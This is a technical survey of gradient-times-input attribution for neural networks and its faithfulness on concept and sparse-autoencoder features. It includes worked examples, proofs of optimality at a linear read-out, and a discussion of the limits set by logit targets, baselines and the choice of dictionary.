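# Gradient times input attribution and its faithfulness in latent space

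## What gradient times input computes and what it means for it to be faithful

Gradient times input is a method for explaining one output of a neural network. It scores each feature by multiplying the feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. The list of scores is called an attribution and is meant to show how much each feature contributed to the output. Researchers first applied the method to image pixels, where its record is poor, and later to the activations inside a network, where its reputation is much better.

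A classifier takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Write $f(x)$ for the logit of the class of interest. Its gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which gives the rate at which the logit changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and the others stay put. Gradient times input gives feature $i$ the score

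$$\phi_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

One reason to work with the logit rather than the probability is that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) pointed out. The *Gradient ⊙ Input* page in the documentation for Xplique, a software library of explanation methods, also recommends using the layer before the softmax. The method needs only one forward pass to compute the logit and one backward pass to compute all the partial derivatives, however many features there are.

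For a model with three features and the logit $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_1x_3$, the input $x = (3, 1, 2)$ gives a logit of $6 - 3 + 6 = 9$. The partial derivatives are $2 + x_3 = 4$ for the first feature, $-3$ for the second and $x_1 = 3$ for the third. Multiplying each by its feature's value gives the scores 12, −3 and 6.

Each score estimates how much the output falls when feature $i$ drops from $x_i$ to zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $f$ as a straight line around the current input, predicts a fall of $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$. In the example, the prediction happens to be exact for each feature alone. Setting $x_1$ to zero takes the logit from 9 to −3, a fall of 12, and the other two scores also match the actual changes. But the scores add up to 15, while setting all three features to zero lowers the logit by only 9, because the product $x_1x_3$ counts in full towards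 the scores of both its factors.

A feature's absence can be represented by a value other than zero. With such a baseline $b_i$, the score becomes $(x_i - b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) apply this form to the internal features of a language model in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*.

Gradient times input began as a fix for saliency, the method in which Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the derivative alone. They reasoned from the linear model, where the size of a weight shows how strongly the score depends on a pixel. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) wrote that multiplying the gradient by the input improves these maps substantially, and justified this with the Taylor argument. Their paper was mainly about a different method, DeepLIFT, and they supported the claim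 with a set of side-by-side maps. They also proved that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards from layer to layer in proportion to each neuron's contribution, reduces to gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear and the bias terms enter the calculation.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a second justification. People who debug linear models routinely look at each coefficient times its feature value, and the gradient is the natural analogue of the coefficients in a deep network. The paper treats this product as only a reasonable starting point, because the gradient can be zero where the function flattens.

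### The same formula inside the network

Nothing in the formula requires the features to be pixels. Choose a hidden layer and split the model there, in the notation of Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad a = h(x).$$

The encoder $h$ turns the input into the activations $a$, and the read-out $g$ turns the activations into the output. The score of coordinate $i$ of the hidden layer is $a_i \, \partial g/\partial a_i$, so the backward pass can stop at that layer.

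A score of this kind describes only the read-out, not which pixels or words made the feature active, so it is narrower in scope than an attribution to the input. The read-out is also easier to attribute at deeper layers, because less of the network's non-linear computation remains in $g$. At the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, $g$ is a weighted sum plus a constant, and Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input is then optimal on three standard faithfulness metrics. The belief that the method is faithful in latent space relies heavily on this case.

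Features in latent space depend on the choice of coordinates. The simplest choice is to treat each raw neuron, one entry of $a$, as a feature. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a person may learn little from its score even if the score is correct.

Concept coefficients are an attempt to do better. One collects the activations of many images of a class as the rows of a matrix $A$ and looks for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, whose weighted sums approximate those rows: $A \approx UV^\top$. For one image this reads $a \approx uV^\top$. The set of directions $V$ is the dictionary and the weights $u$ are the concept coefficients. Fel and colleagues show that the common extraction methods solve this same problem under different constraints. K-means clustering allows each activation only one concept, principal component analysis requires the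 directions to be orthogonal, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative entries in both $U$ and $V$. By the chain rule, the score of concept $j$ is

$$\phi_j = u_j \,\big(v_j \cdot \nabla g(uV^\top)\big),$$

the coefficient times the slope of the read-out along the concept's direction. Summed over all concepts, this gives $uV^\top \cdot \nabla g(uV^\top)$. If the reconstruction were perfect, that sum would equal the total over raw neurons, so a change of dictionary redistributes one fixed total among differently drawn features. Two dictionaries can therefore give quite different accounts of one decision, each faithful for its own features.

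Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features come from the same idea at a larger scale. A small network learns a dictionary with very many directions and computes the coefficients itself, under pressure to keep only a few of them above zero on any input. The one that Xie and Al-Moubayed study has 32,768 features for a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model also has a separate activation at every token (word piece) of the text, so removing a feature from the whole text means removing it at each position. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the first-order effect of such an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations $H$, averaged over prompts, as

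$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $F$ is the model's output, for instance the log-probability of an answer. If the edit sets feature $j$ to zero everywhere, it subtracts the feature's strength times its direction at each position. What comes out is gradient times input summed over positions, with the sign reversed because the edit takes the feature away. Attribution patching is the version in which the replacement comes from another prompt instead of being zero.

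A dictionary only approximates the activation, and the part it misses can be large. Fel and colleagues measured relative reconstruction errors between 0.57 and 0.75 for NMF on the last layers of three image networks. They feed the read-out the reconstruction $uV^\top$, so their scores describe $g(uV^\top)$, which is not quite the original model. Guo and colleagues instead add the missing part back, unchanged, whenever they edit a feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed compare each edited run with an unedited run through the autoencoder, which cancels some of the error but still measures effects on a slightly altered model.

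### Faithfulness and how to test it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and need no explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road is correct, but it scores badly against a box that a person drew around the car. Shrikumar and colleagues first supported gradient times input with side-by-side maps, which are evidence of plausibility.

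Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so most tests put something measurable in its place. The tester changes some features, runs the model again and checks whether the scores predicted what happened. Faithfulness in this sense is agreement with interventions. The basic quantity is the removal effect of feature $i$,

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow b_i}),$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow b_i}$ is the input with feature $i$ at its baseline and everything else unchanged. In latent space, $g$ and $a$ take the places of $f$ and $x$.

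The result depends on the choice of baseline. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) lists the usual options: a point where the output is close to zero, the mean of the training data, or a value from a generative model. A poor choice can invalidate the test. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore define faithfulness by two conditions. The predicted and observed changes must agree within a stated tolerance, and the intervention must put the model in a state that its training covered. These researchers work at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to meet these conditions. Applied strictly, the second condition would disqualify much of the existing evidence, but the concern behind it is sound. When a black square covers part of a photograph, the output may drop simply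 because the network's training data had no such images. Zero is a much more ordinary value for an NMF coefficient or an SAE feature, since most SAE features are at zero on any given input. This is one reason to expect cleaner removal tests in latent space, at least when the test removes only a few features.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every attribution is an approximation that discards information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs. They also note, without endorsing it, that heat-maps depend on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which the product $x_1x_3$ in the worked example violates.

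Three metrics recur in the literature. For the deletion score, from Petsiuk and colleagues, one removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. Let $y_k$ be the output after $k$ removals, with $y_0 = f(x)$. The deletion score is the area under this curve,

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{y_{k-1} + y_k}{2},$$

and lower is better, since removing what matters should make the output collapse quickly. The insertion score is the same area for the opposite procedure, which starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them highest first, so there higher is better. In the example, gradient times input puts the features in the order 1, 3, 2. Deletion takes the logit from 9 to −3, then −3, then 0, with an area of −0.5, the lowest that any of the six possible orders achieves. (Petsiuk and colleagues plot probabilities, for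 which the area cannot be negative.) Insertion gives 7.5, the highest possible.

Deletion and insertion can disagree about which method is better. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux argue in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) that deletion is more trustworthy, because its early steps stay close to the real image while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. They also observe that sharply concentrated maps do well on deletion and spread-out maps do well on insertion. Both scores depend only on the order of the features, so an attribution that is wrong by a factor of ten everywhere scores the same as a correct one.

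MuFidelity uses the sizes as well. Bhatt and colleagues, who call it simply faithfulness, fix a number of features, draw random sets $S$ of that size and compute the correlation

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow b})\Big)$$

between the summed scores of a set and the output drop when the whole set goes to its baseline. With sets of one feature, the worked example gives a perfect 1. With pairs, the summed scores are 9, 18 and 3 against true drops of 9, 12 and 3, and the correlation is 0.95. The middle pair, features 1 and 3, is the one whose product the scores count twice. Multiplying every score by the same positive number would leave muFidelity unchanged, so even a perfect value does not mean that the scores are right in absolute terms. For that one needs a tolerance like the one in the definition of Madsen and colleagues.

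### How much, and in which direction

A signed score indicates both how strongly the output depends on a feature and whether the feature pushes the output up or down. Xie and Al-Moubayed argue that these need separate tests. Their importance faithfulness is the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute changes under intervention, and their directional faithfulness is the same correlation with the signs kept. In the worked example, scores of 12, 3 and 6 would be perfect on importance but wrong about the direction of the second feature. Scores of 1, −1 and 1 would get every direction right but give no information about size. Which error matters more depends on how the scores are used. A wrong sign is tolerable when making a shortlist of features to inspect, but not when choosing a feature to amplify to change a model's behaviour.

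The type of intervention also matters. Xie and Al-Moubayed use ablation, which sets a feature to zero, and steering, which adds an amount to it. To first order, the effect of ablation is the feature's value times the gradient. The effect of steering by a fixed amount is that amount times the gradient, which doesn't depend on the feature's current value, as the formula of Guo and colleagues shows. A feature at zero has a gradient-times-input score of zero, which is correct for ablation, but steering it may still change the output a lot. Gradient times input is therefore the natural estimate for ablation, and the plain gradient is the natural estimate for steering by a small fixed amount. A test that scores either one against the other's intervention partly measures that mismatch.

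### The methods it competes with

*Saliency* is the gradient without the feature value. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute value, and other users keep the sign.

*SmoothGrad* adds Gaussian noise to the features many times and averages the resulting gradients, which evens out fluctuations in the gradient from one point to the next.

*Integrated gradients*, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$ and multiplies each component by the input's difference from the baseline: $(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(b + t(x-b))\,dt$. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. The method takes about 20 to 300 gradient computations.

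*Occlusion* covers part of the input, runs the model again and records the change in output. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). When only one feature is covered, the recorded change is the removal effect itself, and each feature needs its own run.

*RISE*, from Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random subsets of the features and scores each feature by the model's average output over the runs in which that feature stayed visible. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs many runs.

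*Shapley values* come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to the ones before it, over all possible orders of adding features. Exact computation grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice people use *SHAP* estimates.

The worked example shows how these differ, with zero as the baseline and RISE keeping each feature half of the time.

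| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 12 | −3 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 12 | −3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 | −3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 9 | −3 | 3 |
| Saliency (signed) | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| RISE | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the 6 points of the product term evenly between features 1 and 3, so their scores add up to 9. RISE ranks the features correctly but gives feature 2 a positive score even though it lowers the logit. Subtracting the average output over all masks, which is 3, makes that score negative. Even in a model this small, which method does better on muFidelity depends on how many features the test removes at a time. Gradient times input scores 1.00 against 0.99 for integrated gradients when the test removes single features, and 0.95 against 0.98 when it removes pairs.

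## Proof that the scores are exact when the read-out is linear

Fel and colleagues prove two optimality theorems about concept coefficients at the penultimate layer. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the best possible deletion and insertion scores there (Theorem 3.1), as well as the best possible muFidelity score (Theorem 3.2). The proofs need little more than a few lines of algebra.

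### The score is the removal effect

Suppose that the dictionary reproduces the activation perfectly, so that $a = uV^\top$ with $k$ concept coefficients $u_1, \dots, u_k$. Write $W$ for the final layer's weights for the class of interest and $b$ for its constant, the bias. The logit is then

$$y = uV^\top W + b = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i c_i + b, \qquad c_i = V_i^\top W,$$

where $V_i$ is the direction of concept $i$. The number $c_i$ is the concept's read-out weight: the logit rises by $c_i$ when the coefficient rises by one. It is also the partial derivative of $y$ with respect to $u_i$, whatever the value of $u$. Gradient times input is therefore $\phi_i = u_i c_i$.

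Setting coefficient $i$ to zero makes one term of the sum vanish and leaves the rest alone, including the bias:

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_{j} u_j c_j + b\Big) - \Big(\sum_{j \neq i} u_j c_j + b\Big) = u_i c_i.$$

The score therefore equals the removal effect. The Taylor argument gives only an approximation elsewhere in a network, but it is exact here because a linear function is its own first-order expansion. The same subtraction shows that removing any set $S$ of concepts together lowers the logit by $\sum_{i \in S} u_i c_i$, so the $k$ scores are enough to compute the outcome of all $2^k$ possible removals. A linear read-out has no product terms like $x_1x_3$, which the scores would count twice.

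For example, suppose three concepts have coefficients $u = (4, 1, 0.5)$, with read-out weights $(1, 3, -2)$ and a bias of 0.1. The logit is $4 + 3 - 1 + 0.1 = 6.1$, and gradient times input gives the scores $(4, 3, -1)$. Removing the first, second or third concept alone changes the logit to 2.1, 3.1 or 7.1, respectively. Each concept's score is exactly the original logit minus the logit after its removal.

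### Which other methods agree

Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing each concept, so it gives the same scores. Shapley values are also the same, because each concept adds $u_i c_i$ regardless of which others are present, so averaging over orders does not change the result. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as well, because the gradient it averages is constant along the path.

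RISE needs one more step. For concepts, it scales the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of hiding them outright. While concept $i$ stays at full strength, the others keep half of theirs on average, so the expected score is

$$\phi_i^{\text{RISE}} = b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j u_j c_j + u_i c_i\Big).$$

This is half of the gradient-times-input score plus a constant that all concepts share, so it preserves the ranking of the concepts but not the sizes or signs of their scores. In the example, RISE gives 5.1, 4.6 and 2.6.

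Saliency gives only $c_i$, which does not depend on how strongly the concept is present. SmoothGrad also gives $c_i$, since adding noise to the coefficients cannot change a constant gradient. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, gives zero for every concept.

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Deletion score | muFidelity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
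| Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients, Shapley values | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1.43 | 1 |
| RISE | 5.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Saliency (signed), SmoothGrad | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.77 | 0.83 |
| Saliency (absolute) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.43 | −0.19 |

Saliency estimates the effect of adding to a feature, not of removing it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with two investments. One returns 1.05 times the money put in and the other returns 10 times. The second has the larger derivative, so it is the better place for the next dollar. But if someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000.

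The appendix of Fel and colleagues mistakenly gives the closed form of integrated gradients as $\tfrac{1}{2} u_i c_i$, half of the value above. The standard definition of Sundararajan and colleagues takes the derivative of the function at each point of the path. For a linear read-out that derivative is always $c_i$, so its average is also $c_i$. The appendix instead substitutes the scaled coefficients $\alpha u$ and differentiates with respect to $u$, which adds a factor $\alpha$ whose integral from 0 to 1 is one half. The halved scores violate completeness, since in the example they add up to 3 instead of 6. The theorems still hold because halving every score changes neither a ranking nor a correlation.

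Most of this was already known for ordinary input features. Ancona and colleagues showed that on a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT all give each feature its weight times its value, and that the scores of any set of features add up exactly to the effect of removing the set. This is stronger than a perfect muFidelity, because it also fixes the scale of the scores. They also state the converse, that these sums are exact for all sets only if the model is linear. This is not quite true for occlusion alone. The function $u_1^2 + u_2$ is not linear, but its features do not interact, so occlusion is still exact for every set. Gradient times input is not exact for this function, because it gives the first feature $2u_1^2$, twice its true effect. Fel and colleagues extend the earlier work to concept coefficients, include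 RISE and add the result on deletion and insertion.

### Why no other order does better

The deletion score depends only on the order in which concepts are removed. After $n$ removals, the logit equals its starting value minus the sum of the removed concepts' contributions $u_i c_i$. It is lowest when the removed concepts are the $n$ with the largest contributions. Removing concepts in decreasing order of contribution therefore gives the lowest possible logit at every step, and so the smallest area under the deletion curve.

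In the example, removing concepts in the order given by gradient times input produces the curve 6.1, 2.1, −0.9, 0.1. Saliency removes the second concept first and produces 6.1, 3.1, −0.9, 0.1. Both curves rise at the last step because the third concept, which is removed last, contributes −1 to the logit. For insertion, gradient times input produces 0.1, 4.1, 7.1, 6.1 and saliency produces 0.1, 3.1, 7.1, 6.1, so gradient times input does better on both tests. The gap is small here but can be arbitrarily large. If a concept had a coefficient of zero and a read-out weight of 10, saliency would remove it first, and the logit would not change.

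Fel and colleagues use matroids to make the argument. A matroid is a family of sets for which the greedy rule, always taking the heaviest remaining item, produces the heaviest set. Their family consists of all sets of at most $n$ concepts, and the weight of a concept is its contribution to the logit. The proof is by contradiction. If some other set of $n$ concepts were heavier than the greedy one, it would have to contain a concept that outweighs one of the greedy picks, but the greedy rule would have taken that concept earlier. For this simple family, the result means that the $n$ largest numbers have the largest sum. The argument fails once concepts interact, because the best pair may then leave out the best single concept. Fel and colleagues stress that the proof holds only at the penultimate layer.

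Theorem 3.1 also covers any other method that ranks the concepts correctly. It requires that a concept that contributes at least as much as another also scores at least as high. As stated, this condition allows a method that gives all concepts the same score, such as VarGrad, whose scores are all zero here, even though the removal order is then arbitrary. The proof needs the strict version, in which a larger contribution always gets a larger score.

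MuFidelity depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. With $\phi_i = u_i c_i$, the summed scores of a set and the logit drop on its removal both equal $\sum_{i \in S} u_i c_i$, so their correlation is 1. It remains 1 for any scores of the form $\alpha u_i c_i + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this general form. Scores that preserve only the order can have a lower correlation. For example, cubing the example's scores gives 64, 27 and −1, which leaves the deletion score at its optimum but lowers muFidelity for pairs to 0.92.

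RISE correlates perfectly under this metric only if all the removed sets have the same size. Its scores include an additive constant that enters the sum once per removed concept, so the constant doesn't cancel when the set sizes differ. Over all seven non-empty sets in the example, the correlation is 0.81 for RISE and still 1 for gradient times input.

### A logit is not a probability

The theorems treat the logit of one class as the output. But a classifier's prediction depends on how that logit compares with the others, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. A concept can therefore contribute heavily to a logit without affecting the prediction.

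To see this, add a second class to the example, with read-out weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and the same bias. Its logit is 4.1, two points below the first class's, so the first class has a probability of 0.88. Concept 1 has the highest score for the first class, 4, but it adds 4 points to both logits, so removing it leaves the probability at 0.88. Removing concept 2, whose score is 3, lowers the probability to 0.27.

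This is enough to reverse the result on deletion. If we plot the probability instead of the logit, the gradient times input order yields 0.88, 0.88, 0.27, 0.50, with an area of 0.61. The saliency order yields 0.88, 0.27, 0.27, 0.50, with an area of 0.41. Gradient times input, the supposedly optimal method, therefore loses to saliency, which the theorem excludes, even though the read-out is linear. The distinction between logit and probability is easy to miss because papers use the same names for both versions of the metric. *Making Sense of Dependence*, for instance, uses the score after softmax for deletion, insertion and muFidelity on images.

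Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing any probability. They conclude that individual logit gradients may reveal little about how the model tells classes apart, and they recommend running removal tests on probabilities or accuracy. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified an image network in this way. Heat-maps based on its logits moved to an irrelevant corner of the picture, but its predictions did not change.

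At the last layer, the modification consists of adding one common vector to the read-out weights of every class. Lee and Kondor (2026) note in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that this leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it also shifts every concept's score. The shift can matter even in models that nobody has tampered with. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training puts no pressure on a classifier to relate common logit shifts to image features in any systematic way. The proofs do not establish how large the shared part is in ordinary networks, which has to be measured.

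One could use the probability itself as the target. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives the formula. With $G_{r,j}$ for the gradient-times-input score of feature $j$ on the logit of class $r$, and $p_r$ for the probability of that class, the score on the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c\Big(G_{c,j} - \sum_r p_r\, G_{r,j}\Big).$$

The bracket subtracts the feature's probability-weighted average score over the classes, so anything common to all classes cancels out. In the example, concept 1 correctly gets zero. However, the scores are no longer exact because softmax is not linear. Concept 2 gets 0.31, but removing it lowers the probability by 0.61.

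A better target at this layer is the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. This difference is still a weighted sum of the concepts, so the theorems apply in full, and contributions shared by both classes cancel. The example's scores become $(0, 3, -1)$. With only two classes, the target class's probability increases with this difference, so ranking the concepts by these scores also gives the best order for a deletion curve in probabilities. Someone has to choose the comparison class, but that seems acceptable, since the question is usually why the model favors one class over another.

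The choice of target also affects attributions on raw inputs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient-based methods differ considerably between logits and probabilities, though the gap narrows as the number of classes grows.

### Zero as the value for absence

The proof also sets removed coefficients to zero. If the test instead replaces them with their means over the data, the removal effect becomes $(u_i - \bar{u}_i)\,c_i$, where $\bar{u}_i$ is the mean coefficient. If the means in the example are $(3.5, 0, 0.5)$, the removal effects are 0.5, 3 and 0, so the plain scores of 4, 3 and −1 wrongly rank the first concept above the second. Subtracting the baseline from the coefficients before multiplying by the gradient makes the scores exact again. The theorem therefore holds for any fixed baseline, provided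 that the attribution and the test use the same one.

A model's outputs don't determine which baseline is right. Lee and Kondor observe that the biases can absorb a shift of the hidden coordinates. For example, if a neuron has the value 4 and a read-out weight of 1 for some class, we can add 10 to the neuron and subtract 10 from that class's bias, then adjust the other classes' biases to match their weights. Every logit stays the same, but the neuron's score for that class goes from 4 to 14. Ancona and colleagues call zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice for inputs.

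The last requirement is that only the linear map comes between the chosen layer and the output. Some networks don't meet it. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) notes that some models pass their logits through a function that keeps them within fixed bounds, and many language models rescale the last activations before the final linear map. If the bounding function is strictly increasing, the best removal order stays the same, but the sizes of the scores are no longer exact. Rescaling can cause larger errors because removing one concept then changes the effective strength of the others.

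### What the dictionary leaves out

With the part $e$ that a real dictionary misses, the activation is $a = uV^\top + e$ and the model's actual logit is

$$\sum_i u_i c_i + e \cdot W + b.$$

The scores cover the first term. The theorems are silent about the second, because Fel and colleagues evaluate the metrics on the reconstruction.

At the last layer, this gap does not distort the individual scores. If $e \cdot W$ is 2, the actual logit is 8.1. Subtracting concept 1 from the real activation lowers the logit to 4.1, a fall of 4, as before. However, removing all three concepts leaves a logit of 2.1, so the concept scores miss 2 of the 8 points above the bias.

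The paper's reconstruction errors are slightly lower for principal component analysis than for NMF and higher for K-means. They measure the length of $e$, but the logit also depends on its direction, so they do not show how large this remainder is. An error along $W$ could account for a large part of the decision even if it is much shorter than an error at right angles to $W$, which does not change the logit. Computing $e \cdot W$ takes one dot product per image, so anyone who reports concept scores could report it too.

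The proofs hold however one finds $V$, so even a dictionary of random directions gets a perfect muFidelity and the best possible deletion score for its own concepts. The proofs show that the attribution scores are exact for the given concepts, but neither they nor the metrics show whether those concepts are the right ones.

### Different dictionaries give different scores

Dictionaries that reconstruct an activation perfectly can still give different scores. For example, a layer with two neurons, activation $a = (3, 2)$, read-out weights $W = (2, -1)$ and no bias gives a logit of $6 - 2 = 4$. Two dictionaries that both reproduce the activation exactly, with non-negative entries throughout, split this logit into scores as follows.

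| Directions | Coefficients | Read-out weights | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 2 and −1 | 6 and −2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

Under the first dictionary, one concept raises the logit and the other lowers it, while under the second, both concepts raise it equally. The direction $(1, 0)$ appears in both dictionaries with the same read-out weight, but its score is 6 in the first and 2 in the second, because a concept's coefficient depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary. Both sets of scores satisfy the theorems. Removing $(1, 0)$ lowers the logit by 6 under the first dictionary and by 2 under the second, since the two removals leave different activations.

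A larger dictionary can also allow different coefficients for the same activation. If all three directions are available, the activation equals $(3-t)$ times the first, $(2-t)$ times the second and $t$ times the third direction, for any $t$ between 0 and 2. The score of the third concept is then $t$, so it depends on the procedure that picks the coefficients. The same is true of sparse autoencoders, which have far more directions than neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that graphs of sparse features may be more meaningful than graphs of neurons but depend more on the method used to learn the dictionary.

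Raw neurons are not a neutral choice of coordinates either, because the outputs alone do not determine which coordinates are natural. Lee and Kondor show that one can apply any invertible linear map to the last hidden layer and undo it in the read-out weights without changing any output. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, that two models with linear read-outs and identical scores must be related in this way.

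How much this matters in practice depends partly on how stable the extraction is. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the concepts across runs and measured how far their directions had moved. On their scale, where lower is more stable, principal component analysis, which reconstructs best, scored about 0.4, NMF about 0.15 and K-means between 0.04 and 0.08. Someone who relies on concept scores should therefore at least repeat the extraction on other images and check whether the explanation of a decision stays roughly the same.

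Later users have been less cautious. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies concepts in DINO, a vision model trained without labels, and attaches linear read-outs for particular tasks. It multiplies each concept's average activation by its read-out weight and cites Fel and colleagues' theorem to call this a "principled and canonical measure of concept importance for linear readouts". The theorem applies because it requires a linear read-out but not a particular layer. Calling the measure "principled" seems fair, but it is canonical only for a fixed dictionary.

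### Is the proof circular?

The metrics measure how the output changes when concepts are set to zero. With a linear read-out, gradient times input computes exactly this change, so it scores perfectly. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises the problem more generally. Such a metric depends only on the model's outputs and the explanation, so one can search directly for the explanation that maximises it. The paper proves that occlusion maximises a metric that compares the ranking of features with the effects of deleting them.

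Which attribution is optimal depends on the intervention used to judge it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines the error of an explanation relative to a chosen kind of perturbation and derives the best explanation for each. As the perturbations shrink towards zero, the best explanation approaches the plain gradient, and another choice of perturbation leads to Shapley values. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) defines faithfulness, roughly, by whether the sign of a score matches the direction in which the output moves when the feature changes. Under that definition the plain gradient is faithful for every linear classifier, the same case in which Fel and colleagues' theorems rule it out. The results are compatible because the gradient measures how the output responds to a change in the feature, while the product measures how much the feature's current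 value contributes to the output.

The theorems are not independent evidence for the metrics, as the objection says. If removal to zero is a poor test of what a model relies on, a perfect result on that test means little. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives one reason to doubt such tests, at least on text. It shows that manipulating the model's confidence can inflate two common removal scores without changing the predictions or explanations.

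The result is still informative for anyone who accepts removal as the test, because one number per concept predicts the effect of every joint removal, which is impossible for most functions. The result can also reveal software errors. If a supposedly linear read-out yields a muFidelity below 1 on logits, the code has a mistake or there is an unnoticed operation between the layer and the output.

However, the proof gives no reason to prefer gradient times input to the methods that produce the same scores. The usual compute advantage of gradient times input is small here, because the read-out is a single weighted sum and occlusion also takes almost no compute. Fel and colleagues use integrated gradients for the rest of their paper. The proofs do not cover their experimental measurements at earlier layers, where the methods give different scores.

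## Where the approximation breaks when the read-out is not linear

Gradient times input is exact for a linear read-out, but even one non-linear unit between the chosen layer and the output makes the score an estimate. The error depends on how much the output's slope changes between the feature's current value and zero.

### The error of a first-order estimate

Hold every feature except one fixed, and write $q(t)$ for the output when feature $i$ has the value $t$. With zero as the baseline, the removal effect is $\Delta_i = q(a_i) - q(0)$ and the score is $\phi_i = a_i\,q'(a_i)$. Taylor's theorem, applied at the current value, gives

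$$q(0) = q(a_i) - a_i\,q'(a_i) + \int_0^{a_i} s\,q''(s)\,ds.$$

Dropping the integral yields the estimate $\Delta_i \approx \phi_i$, so the integral is the error:

$$\phi_i - \Delta_i = \int_0^{a_i} s\,q''(s)\,ds.$$

If the curvature $q''$ is roughly constant, the error is about $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2\,q''$, so a feature twice as active has four times the error. For a positive feature, the score is too high where the output curves upwards and too low where it curves downwards.

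Ancona and colleagues write the removal effect as the feature's value times the average slope between zero and that value. Gradient times input uses only the slope at that value. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of research on the inner structures of networks, describes this as a limitation of gradient attribution to internal neurons, because such explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them.

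The error is zero whenever the output is a straight line in each feature separately, because $q''$ is then zero. The earlier example $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_1x_3$ is not linear, but it is a straight line in each feature when the other two stay fixed, so its scores matched all three removal effects. This match is guaranteed only for one removal at a time. If a test removes $m$ factors of the same product together, the product disappears once but the summed scores count it $m$ times.

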